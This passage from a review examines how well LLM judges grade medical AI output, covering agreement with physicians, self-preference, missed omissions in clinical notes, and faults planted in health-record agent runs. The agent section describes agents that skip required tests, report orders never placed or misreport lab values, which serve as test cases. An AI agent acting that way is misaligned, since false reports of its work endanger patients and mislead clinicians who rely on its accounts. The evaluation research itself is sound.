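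Earlier judges agreed with experts less often. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers. The judge made the same choice as the dietitians 68% of the time and the psychologists 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) summarises the same work and adds that experts agreed with one another 72% to 75% of the time. It also reports that the judges agreed with laypeople 80% of the time, so their preferences were apparently closer to a layperson's than to an expert's.

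### The Mayo Clinic judge

The best evidence for a judge in use comes from the Mayo Clinic. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied 1,285 exchanges between 112 patients and AIVA, an assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians graded each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. They first decided whether AIVA was meant to answer the question, then whether it had handled the question properly, which gives four possible verdicts. The judge gave the same verdict as the physicians in 93.1% of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

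Collaco and colleagues also reduced the four verdicts to two.

| | Physicians: incorrect | Physicians: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| Judge: correct | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| Total | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

The judge caught 90.2% of the incorrect responses and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the correct ones. When it flagged a response, it was right 86.6% of the time. The paper gives the judge's "sensitivity" as 94.6%, but that is the share of correct responses it recognised as correct. "Incorrect" responses include failings such as an unnecessary referral to emergency services, so the 90.2% isn't quite sensitivity to harm.

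The set-up helps to explain this strong result. The researchers gave the judge the physicians' own decision rules to follow, examples of each verdict, and the Mayo Clinic's approved guidance to check against, so it didn't have to decide in general whether a response was good. They had also refined its instructions on 132 questions that physicians made up for the purpose, before running it on the real exchanges.

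The judge estimated AIVA's overall accuracy at 71.1%, close to the physicians' 72.2%, because its 50 overly strict verdicts and 35 overly lenient ones mostly cancelled out. A hospital could therefore use the judge to notice that the assistant is getting worse, but would still miss about one in ten of the individual mistakes.

Collaco and colleagues reviewed 50 responses that the judge had graded more harshly than the physicians did. In half of them, the judge marked AIVA down for not addressing the specific question, and in only three for leaving out a safety warning. They did not review in the same way the 35 incorrect responses that the judge passed, which matter more for safety.

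### What "as good as another physician" means

If an LLM judge agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another, its verdicts are no more unusual than a typical physician's, but how good a standard that is depends on the physicians.

HealthBench's physicians often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion and usually graded by two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and agreed on 77.5%, but two people who each ticked "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65%. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

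Differences in how strict physicians are accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% was particular to the case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test-case writers can therefore remove a little of the disagreement by filling in missing details.

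Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the borderline ones. This is partly because Borgohain and Mariathas used the same votes to measure both quality and agreement, but a weaker pattern remained when they left out the vote they were trying to predict. A judge can therefore match the physicians' agreement rate while making much worse mistakes. Suppose two physicians agree on 90 of 100 answers and disagree on 10 borderline ones. A judge that passes 10 clearly dangerous answers and matches a physician on the other 90 also has 90% agreement.

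*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* provides a real example, although its models sorted patients rather than judging answers. Eight clinicians and eleven models sorted 30 written cases into three levels of cardiovascular risk. The clinicians' weighted kappas, measured against an agreed reference, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled value of 0.52. Five models matched or exceeded the pooled value. However, no clinician was wrong by two levels, while several of the models' outputs were. Because the clinicians' scores varied so widely, whether a model is as good as a clinician also depends heavily on which clinician it is compared with.

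### How 98% agreement can hide every severe error

The following table summarizes ratings of 1,000 hypothetical answers. The LLM judge agrees with clinicians about every acceptable answer and every minor flaw, but rates all 20 severe errors as acceptable.

| | Clinicians: acceptable | Clinicians: minor flaw | Clinicians: severe error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 800 | 0 | 20 | 820 |
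| Judge: minor flaw | 0 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Judge: severe error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 180 | 20 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. Kappa doesn't reveal the problem here. The agreement expected by chance is 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.688, so

kappa = (0.98 − 0.688) / (1 − 0.688) = 0.94

The judge gets a nearly perfect score because it is good at spotting minor flaws. A weighted kappa, which counts a two-step mistake as four times as bad as a one-step mistake, is still 0.78, the same as the median kappa Li and colleagues found in their review.

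Some researchers prefer Gwet's agreement coefficient because kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is rare. But Gwet's coefficient can be misleadingly high when the rare label is a severe error. If 2% of answers contain a severe error, a judge that never flags anything still has a coefficient of 0.98. Testing whether a judge catches severe errors therefore requires counting how many of them it flags.

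Diekmann and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they had five open models, all now old, grade 1,080 answers to public health questions, each also graded by three annotators with medical or public health training. The judges' average accuracy was 95% for inappropriate content, 97% for bias and 98% for agreement with scientific consensus. But nearly all the answers were fine on these criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the judges would detect a problem. Two of the judges, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, had identical accuracy on all eight criteria, as would happen if both nearly always gave the most common label.

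Diekmann and colleagues argue that the judges weren't doing this, at least for scientific consensus, because they caught 34 of 35 answers containing deliberate errors. The judges' accuracy varied more where the labels varied more, ranging from 13% to 89% on whether content was missing.

### The German audit

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, examined much more than overall agreement. They had six judges grade four sets of German texts that clinicians had already graded for earlier studies at a university hospital.

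| Texts | The judge's task | Clinicians' grading |
|---|---|---|
| AI summaries of 105 radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score seven criteria from 1 to 5 | 2,695 ratings |
| 97 AI summaries of nursing records | Score eight criteria from 1 to 5 and check two for stigmatising language | 3,990 ratings |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one human-written and one AI-written | Choose the better one on five criteria | 700 ratings |
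| 710 sections of AI-written letters explaining cancer treatment recommendations to patients | Flag sections that contain an error | Two oncologists |

The judges were open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Pakull and colleagues chose them because hospitals can run them on their own computers, and European data protection law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. They tested each judge with three kinds of instructions: the criteria alone, the criteria with the detailed rules used to train the human raters, and the criteria with example judgments. They also tested a majority vote of three judges.

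The letters to cancer patients were the most direct test of safety. The LLM judges caught between 13% and 90% of the harmful errors, depending on the model and its instructions. MedGemma, the only model with extra medical training, had the lowest rate. A large Qwen model from Alibaba had the highest, but a version of it that reasons before answering caught only 62% with the same instructions.

The Qwen set-up that caught 90% of the errors, the most of any set-up tested, had the lowest agreement with the oncologists. Its Gwet's coefficient was 0.52, compared with a median of about 0.84, because it raised so many false alarms. A hospital that picked its judge by agreement would have rejected this set-up.

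When the researchers swapped the order of the two discharge summaries, judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. MedGemma agreed with the clinicians 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was much steadier, at 50% and 48%, but its agreement still wasn't good.

Clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the AI-written one in 7.4%, and called the rest a tie. When gpt-oss-120b judged instead, it chose the AI-written summary in 33.7% of comparisons. For every LLM judge, when swapping the order of the summaries changed a verdict, the change favoured the AI-written summary far more often than the human-written one.

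Other judges switched to the AI-written summaries more readily than the Qwen judge did, even though the same Qwen model had written them. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the judges share a preference for the surface style of LLM text. If so, choosing a judge from a different company won't remove the bias when LLM text is compared with human writing.

The audit's results are consistent with a length bias, though it didn't measure it directly. On summaries of medical reports, gpt-oss-120b gave higher marks for succinctness than the clinicians did almost every time, by an average of 1.3 points out of 5. It also overrated the summaries' accuracy and underrated their thoroughness. Even when the judge is unbiased, the rubric can favour long answers. Bedi and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics reward exhaustive, cautious answers, and a longer answer has more chances to meet each criterion.

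On the 1-to-5 ratings, the judges' scores diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. This is partly because the measure compares the judge's spread of scores with the experts'. If the judge gives a 4, there is no overlap when every expert gives a 5, but there is when the experts' scores range from 3 to 5. The judges' average error in points fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose, and in the comparisons of discharge summaries, the judges were least accurate where the experts had split. The audit shows that judges can be wrong on cases experts find clear, but it doesn't show that they make their biggest mistakes there.

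**Decisions changed.** Pakull and colleagues asked what would have happened if a judge had replaced the clinicians. For each task format, they used a judge that had matched the experts well.

| Format | Effect of replacing the clinicians | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.2% of ratings changed category | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Comparisons | 41.7% of pairs had a different winner | 26.9% to 58.4% |
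| Error detection | 10% of major or critical errors went undetected | 5% to 18% |

The 57.2% includes ratings that moved by a single point, and replacing the panel with one clinician would have changed some ratings too. But the researchers picked the judges using the same data on which they measured the changes, so the figures make the judges look somewhat better than they are.

None of the usual remedies helped consistently. Adding detailed rules made every judge's 1-to-5 scores less accurate. Examples helped in the comparisons, but they lowered the best Qwen model's error detection rate by 15 percentage points. The majority vote brought no clear gain. Pakull and colleagues conclude that a judge could help clinicians by flagging texts for them to check but shouldn't replace them.

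The audit covers one hospital and only 35 pairs of discharge summaries. Larger commercial models might do better. Each task format also used different texts, which may explain some of the differences between formats.

### MedQADE: self-preference and abstention

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) included some newer commercial models and used a simpler task. Its benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 exam-style statements in German, each with a gap to fill. Five models filled the gaps, producing 19,000 short answers. Ten physicians and nine judges then marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. Both groups could see a reference answer.

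On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the average kappa was 0.612 between two physicians and 0.709 between one physician and the majority of the other nine. The second figure is higher because a majority vote evens out some individual errors, so a judge can look better or worse depending on which figure a study compares it with. Philipp and colleagues used 0.709 because they compared the judges with the physicians' majority. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694, GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.616, and the weakest, a small Gemma model, reached 0.327. The researchers describe the best judges as approaching physician agreement on this task, but caution that overlapping confidence intervals don't establish equivalence and that the results don't establish clinical safety.

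Five of the judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers tested for self-preference by comparing each judge's marks for its own answers with the average mark that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five marked their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points higher, while Qwen3-4B marked its own 4.4 points lower. Judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family in five out of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

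Biases of this size could change a ranking. By the physicians' marks, the best answering model got 66.0% right and the runner-up 56.6%, a gap of 9.4 points. However, some of the measured self-preference may be leniency towards every model, which the comparison doesn't subtract.

Seven of the nine LLM judges abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. A hospital therefore can't rely on these judges to pick out the cases a physician should look at. Philipp and colleagues don't claim that more abstention would fix this, because they didn't test whether judges abstain on the answers they would otherwise get wrong.

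### When the judge makes the same mistake as the system

A judge may also pass a wrong answer because it has learned the same falsehood as the system it is grading. In the earlier example of the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, if training has led both the system and the judge to treat the combination as safe, the judge will mark the dangerous answer as accurate. It may even mark down a competing system for advising against ibuprofen. Careful instructions won't help much, because the judge would still apply them using the wrong facts.

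Agreement between models is poor evidence that an answer is correct, because the models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers and each of two judges misses 10 of them. If the judges' misses are unrelated, about one wrong answer gets past both. If they miss the same 10 because they learned from the same faulty material, a third judge with the same training will miss those 10 too.

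MedQADE's results give a rough idea of how much judges' errors overlap. Philipp and colleagues tested majority votes by every combination of three, five or seven judges, drawn from seven of their judges. The best combination by kappa had five members, each of which agreed with the physicians on 81% to 88% of answers. If their errors had been unrelated, their majority vote would have agreed with the physicians about 96% of the time. But no combination beat Gemini 3 Flash alone, at 87.8%, so the judges must have been wrong about many of the same answers. Shared falsehoods are one possible reason, but some questions are also hard for everyone, and the physicians' majority will sometimes have been wrong.

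Juries can still be worthwhile. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the jury of ten agreed with the physicians substantially better than any of its members did. The task was checking whether particular facts appeared in a summary, which depends less on the models' medical knowledge.

The one deliberate error that the judges missed in Diekmann and colleagues' test looks like a shared mistake. The answer claimed that people can catch Kyasanur Forest disease, a viral infection, from unpasteurised milk. This is false, but several better-known infections that people catch from animals do spread this way, so the claim sounds plausible. The researchers had also withheld the reference answers, so the judges had only their own knowledge to rely on.

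At the Mayo Clinic, AIVA and its judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collaco and colleagues warn that using the same model for both may have influenced their results, and that the two could make correlated errors because they draw on overlapping clinical evidence. They gave the judge a separate knowledge base, which should help when AIVA makes an error because it failed to find a document. Physicians also graded every exchange, so the 35 incorrect responses that the judge passed already include any shared mistakes the physicians noticed. If the hospital later replaced the model behind AIVA and let the judge grade it alone, no one would know how many incorrect responses the judge had passed.

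## Omissions and unsafe steps that judges fail to detect

Researchers can measure how many errors a judge misses by planting the errors themselves. They copy an output they know to be correct, add one mistake to the copy, and have the judge grade each version separately. Since the versions differ only in that mistake, a judge that passes the original and flags the copy is probably responding to the mistake.

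A judge that flags everything will have a high detection rate, so the judge has to grade the correct versions too. For example, two judges could each grade a correct and a flawed version of 100 discharge letters.

| | Flawed letters flagged | Correct letters flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| Judge B | 40 | 3 | 37 |

Judge A detects 90% of the errors, but only because it flags nearly every letter. Judge B misses more errors but is far more useful, because most of the letters it flags contain an error.

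Two studies tested medical judges by planting errors for them to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, planted errors in clinical notes. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted them in the work of AI agents that look things up and place orders in health records. Both studies report discrimination, meaning how well a judge tells flawed versions from correct ones, but on different scales.

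In their study of notes, Fox and colleagues add the share of pairs in which the flawed version gets the lower score to half the share of ties, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the study of agents, Ghafouri subtracts the share of correct versions flagged from the share of flawed versions flagged, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judge A would score 0.02 on Ghafouri's scale and Judge B 0.37. For judges that only pass or flag, Fox's measure equals 0.5 plus half of Ghafouri's, which gives 0.51 for Judge A and about 0.69 for Judge B. A score of 0.6 is therefore weak on Fox's scale but fairly good on Ghafouri's.

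### How to make a note with a known hole in it

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of such notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Omissions are hard to notice later. If a note leaves out an allergy that the patient mentioned, the next clinician cannot tell from the note that it is missing.

The researchers needed complete notes before they could plant omissions in them. Published collections of mock consultations include clinician-written notes, but when Fox and colleagues had a model audit 98 of these against the transcripts, it found at least one material discrepancy in every note and an average of 7 to 11 per note. The audit was strict and some notes were brief by design, but a judge's score would still mean little if the "correct" notes already had that many gaps.

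The researchers therefore started from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note, three more model checks audited the list, and the researchers used the audited list to repair the clinician's note. They tested the listing step on consultations they had written themselves, where it recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human writers had recorded.

About a third of the facts in the repaired notes appeared in more than one place, which made them hard to remove completely. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of attempts failed their checks, mostly because some form of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. They deliberately kept some partial removals, since real omissions can also be partial.

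| Planted error | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fact removed completely | 150 |
| Fact removed, but a fragment remains | 86 |
| Fact removed from its main place, but restated elsewhere | 57 |
| False statement added | 95 |
| Correct statement altered | 107 |

The main test uses these 495 pairs, built on 112 complete notes. It excludes five of the full set's 500 pairs because they came from consultations that the researchers had used to develop a prompt. Two models also graded each fact's importance using a written rubric. A fact counts as critical if losing it could change what the next clinician does or remove a safety net, such as an allergy warning. Two models grading importance without the rubric had a kappa of only 0.18, while the two that set the final grades with it reached 0.66.

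### Judges find false statements and miss absent ones

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs that combined three choices. The judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports the note) or both faithfulness and completeness. It gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran it either once or eight times. Four of the eight designs show the pattern.

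| What the judge checked and how it answered | Discrimination, added or altered | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Both, yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both, score, once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both, score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

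Across all eight designs, discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even 0.63 overstates how well a design would detect omissions in practice, because a hospital has no complete version of the note to compare with. On single notes, even the best design flagged notes with an omission barely more often than notes without one.

The results on false statements held when checked against outside labels. The researchers tested their best design on clinical texts in which physicians had labelled errors, and discrimination was 0.83. None of the labelled errors were omissions.

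The judge in these tests was a single model from OpenAI's GPT family, which answered without reasoning first. Fox and colleagues chose this setup to match the time and money that companies usually spend on a judge. When they repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, discrimination was about 0.95 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of the Gemini designs flagged around 20% of notes with an omission and under 4% of complete notes. A better model can evidently find more omissions, but the Gemini model still detected them less reliably than added or altered content.

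The researchers think judges have more trouble with omissions than with false statements because an omission leaves no text to check against the transcript. They draw on AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models compared edited documents with the originals. The models found insertions easily but did much worse on deletions, though marking each gap recovered much of the lost performance. Nobody can mark the gaps in a clinical note this way without already knowing what is missing.

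### Five remedies that did not help enough

Each of the three remedies in the table (asking about completeness, using a score, and asking eight times) added about 0.04 or 0.05 to discrimination on average. Together they raised it from 0.50 to 0.63, but the judge was still not usable on single notes.

The fourth was rewording the judge's instructions. The team's own production judge had an instruction that omissions were not errors. Deleting it did not help. Telling the judge to report omissions raised its detection rate to 26%, from 13% with the instruction merely deleted, and false alarms stayed at 12%, but discrimination was still only 0.56.

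Changes to the wording of a judge's instructions can also look much better than they are if a developer checks only the detection rate. On the physician-labelled texts, adding completeness to the instructions raised the detection rate from 88% to 97%, but false alarms also rose from 53% to 73%. The judge was no better at separating texts with errors from those without.

The fifth remedy used software that rewrites a judge's instructions, tests each version and keeps the ones that score higher. The most promising version improved discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but was 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new ones.

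### One consultation, checked two ways

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note, instead of asking whether anything was missing. The details of the following consultation are invented, but the verdicts follow one of the study's cases.

A woman has pain under her right ribs. When the doctor presses there as she breathes in, the pain makes her stop mid-breath. This is a positive Murphy's sign, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The complete note records it under "Examination" and again in the doctor's impression at the end. One flawed copy of the note omits both mentions, and another omits only the one under "Examination".

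A judge using the ordinary method reads the transcript and a note, then checks whether the note is accurate and complete. It passes all three versions of the note. Every sentence in them matches something in the transcript, and the flawed copies read well.

In the fact-by-fact method, a model first lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note. A second step drops weak or repeated items and grades the rest by importance. The model then checks whether each fact is in the note. The method flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

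| Fact from the transcript | Importance | Complete note | Both mentions removed | Examination mention removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Murphy's sign | Critical | Present | Absent | Present |
| Allergic to clindamycin | Critical | Present | Present | Present |
| Told to go to hospital if she gets a fever | Critical | Present | Present | Present |
| Pain began two days ago | Supporting | Present | Present | Present |
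| Works as a teacher | Supporting | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Verdict | | Pass | Flag | Pass |

The flag identifies the missing Murphy's sign, so a doctor can correct the note without rereading the whole transcript. In the study's case, a physician blinded to both methods' conclusions agreed that the finding was missing. Neither method caught the omission in the copy that kept the sign in the impression but left it out of the examination section. A reader who goes straight to that section would think the examination was normal.

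The patient's job is missing from every version, including the complete one, because doctors reasonably leave out minor details. When Fox and colleagues also let supporting facts trigger a flag, the detection rate rose to 59%, but the method flagged 36% of complete notes.

### How much fact-by-fact checking recovers

The researchers tested this procedure in two forms. One is the pipeline just described, which runs each stage as a separate step. The other uses a single long prompt to have one model list the facts, check them all and give a score out of 10, with any score below 10 counting as a flag. This prompt came from an early run of the automated rewriting software. It performed poorly until the researchers let the model reason, which the model needed to do to follow the prompt's instructions.

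| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Discrimination, added or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight ordinary designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.94 |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.66 |
| Single long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.98 |

The pipeline caught 39.7% of critical omissions and the long prompt caught 58.9%. The pipeline cost 45 cents per note and the prompt under 5 cents, but the prompt flags a note only with a number, which doesn't show what is missing. In the 57 cases where the note restated the removed fact elsewhere, the pipeline caught none of the omissions and the prompt caught 4.

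The pipeline is also poor at detecting false statements, because an invented examination finding doesn't remove any real fact. A hospital that used it would need an ordinary judge as well.

Extra reasoning time explains only part of the improvement. On a subset of 151 pairs, extra reasoning time raised an ordinary judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, while a simpler version of the pipeline reached 0.79 without it. Giving the ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts, but still asking for one overall score, raised discrimination to 0.63. The rest of the gain came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

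Averaging those verdicts loses most of the gain. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average detected 7.6% of the omissions in the subset, compared with 20.6% for the rule about critical facts.

The same problem affects the weighted rubrics and checklists that developers use to compare medical models. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered most low-stakes items about administration and communication but often left out emergency advice or warnings about unsafe treatments. The review recommends capping an answer's score when it omits a safety-critical item, so that points for other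 items can't make up for the omission.

### Who ran the omission study and what it leaves open

Fox and colleagues did the study at Composo and declare that they build AI evaluation tools commercially. They designed the pipeline they recommend, so they stand to gain from a finding that ordinary judges fail and theirs does better. They did report unfavorable results. Their own production judge scored 0.52 on omissions, and the cheap prompt caught more than the pipeline did. They also published the pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts, so anyone can check the numbers.

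A more serious concern is that the pipeline resembles the process that created the test, since both begin by having the same model list facts from the transcript. The researchers respond that a simpler fact-checking method, with different prompts and a different model listing the facts, did about as well on the same pairs (0.80). This makes it unlikely that shared wording explains the gain, but it doesn't show whether the listed facts are the ones clinicians would consider missing from a note.

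Clinicians have so far provided little evidence on that question. One physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was an author of the study, and no one outside the team has reviewed the judges' verdicts.

The rates also changed a great deal on notes written by commercial scribes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 of these notes, including 87 with an omission verified by an earlier audit. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others, while the long prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Commercial notes leave out more facts, and some of the supposed false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. After they reset the prompt's cut-off using these notes, it caught 32.2% of the omissions with a 5.2% false-alarm rate. A hospital would have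 to reset the cut-off using its own notes before relying on the method.

The pipeline flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission. In 34 of those 45, it identified the same missing fact as the audit, based on an automatic comparison of the wording.

### An independent test of completeness judges

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reached a similar conclusion about ordinary judges when they studied answers to patients' questions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* tests three models as judges, each with several kinds of instructions. Its main measure is the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer worse than a randomly chosen complete one. As on the scale used for the notes, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

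In a set of 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, clinicians recorded every omission and how much harm it could do. LLM judges' AUC for detecting incomplete answers in this set ranged from 0.49 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On 1,281 HealthBench conversations it ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, though GPT-4.1 had produced the reference labels for that set by applying physicians' criteria. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers in either set, a clinician using the best judge would still have to read at least 90% of all the answers.

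Adding examples to the instructions mostly made the judges stricter. On HealthBench with a three-point scale, the share of incomplete answers that Llama 3.3 caught rose from 4% to 47%, and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63. GPT-5 Mini's share rose from 39% to 57%, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58. GPT-5 Mini was the strongest model in the study, and newer models might do better.

The judges often flagged an answer for a different reason than the clinician did. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission only 24.6% of the time and entirely different ones 30.2% of the time. In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician wanted the answer to warn her against weights that could fall on her abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's comments would have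 made the answer longer without adding the clinician's warning. These percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini sorted the reasons, with only 20 hand-labelled examples to guide it.

Checklists did not help either when the model had to write them. On the clinician-labelled answers, judges that wrote their own criteria had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51. Fact-by-fact checking is probably limited to tasks where a source contains the needed facts, as a consultation transcript does for a note. No such source exists for a patient's question, and a model that omits falling weights from its answer may also omit them from its checklist.

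### Physicians miss omissions too

Human reviewers also miss many errors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients that contained planted errors and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions. The pipeline and the long prompt caught roughly the same share in notes, so a hospital that rejects these methods for missing most omissions can't assume that a busy doctor would find them.

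The tasks differed, and Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on their own notes. Published detection rates for human reviewers range from about 25% to 92%, and the higher rates come from easier tasks. A fair comparison would also require counting how often the physicians objected to correct drafts.

The physicians in Biro's study caught factual errors and omissions at about the same rate. LLM judges catch omissions at a much lower rate than factual errors, so a developer who tests a judge only on factual errors will badly overestimate how many omissions it finds.

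### Unsafe steps behind a correct answer

An agent working in a health record can leave out an action as well as a fact. Suppose a doctor tells an agent to check a patient's potassium and order a supplement if it is low. The agent orders the supplement without looking up the blood test, then reports that it placed the order. If the potassium happens to be low, the order and the report are both correct, but the agent would have done the same for a patient whose potassium was already dangerously high.

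Ghafouri used MedAgentBench, a simulated record system with physician-written tasks, to test whether judges notice such steps. The study began with 193 correct runs, 137 from AI agents and 56 from scripts. Ghafouri then made 416 copies with one planted fault each. Ghafouri also made 60 copies with harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, and found that judges mostly weren't just reacting to any change.

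Six open-weight models served as judges and received different amounts of evidence. The following results are from judges that were told to examine each step. A "severe" fault is one that could cause permanent harm or death.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged by the fault | Discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged | Severe faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
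| Plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
| Plus the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect a fault that left the answer unchanged, because the correct and faulty versions looked identical. They still flagged more than half of the correct runs. When they also saw the agent's actions, they caught every severe fault but flagged 39% of the correct runs, so the detection rate alone would make the judges look more accurate than they were.

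Showing judges the record system's responses most improved their detection of faults in the reported answer. For example, if an agent reports a potassium of 4.1 when the record has 3.1, a judge without the record has nothing to compare the number with. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered discrimination on these misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation makes the wrong number more believable. The choice of instructions mattered much less than the evidence, so developers should give a judge the underlying record before spending time on its prompt.

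Misreported values remained the hardest fault to detect. In a check of 40 wrongly passed runs, the judges wrote in nine of their explanations that the reported value contradicted the record, but they passed those runs anyway.

In nine of the faulty runs, the agent ordered ten times the correct dose of potassium or magnesium. MedGemma, a medically trained judge, passed four of these runs, while the other five judges caught all nine. Gemma 3, the general model of the same size, had better discrimination overall (0.81 against 0.73 for MedGemma). MedGemma had also caught the smallest share of harmful errors in the German audit, so medical training is no reason to trust a judge without testing it.

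### Adding a rule-based checker

A conventional program can detect some of these faults without a language model. Ghafouri wrote one that checks each run against fixed rules, such as whether the patient's identity matches and whether the agent looked up a required test before placing an order. The table compares this program with MedAgentBench's own grader and with a majority vote of the six judges, which were given the full run.

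| Planted fault | Number | MedAgentBench's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Order contradicts a test result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required test not looked up | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
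| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

MedAgentBench's grader passed every run in which the agent had skipped a required test, because it grades only answers and orders, not how the agent reached them. It also relies on reference answers, which don't exist for new patients. The checker and the judges don't need reference answers, and together they caught 97% of the faults. The checker caught skipped tests and false claims of completion, and the judges caught wrong units and codes. Adding judges helped less, since they tended to miss the same faults. Combining all six raised discrimination only from 0.81 to about 0.85.

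The 97% probably overstates what a hospital could expect. The same person chose the faults and wrote the rules, and several of the rules correspond directly to a fault. The test also can't measure false alarms properly, because Ghafouri took the correct versions only from runs that had already passed the checker. Better evidence on false alarms comes from 587 unaltered agent runs that MedAgentBench's grader had accepted, of which the checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent rightly placed no order but never looked up the test result that justified the decision.

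The study is an unfunded preprint with a single author. Fixed rules set the severity grades, which no clinician reviewed. Only 12 of the 416 faults counted as severe, so the finding about overdoses rests on nine cases. The tasks were short, each faulty run contained one fault, and nearly all the correct medication orders came from scripts rather than agents. In real use, most runs would contain no fault. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right.

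## Why rare harms escape automated grading

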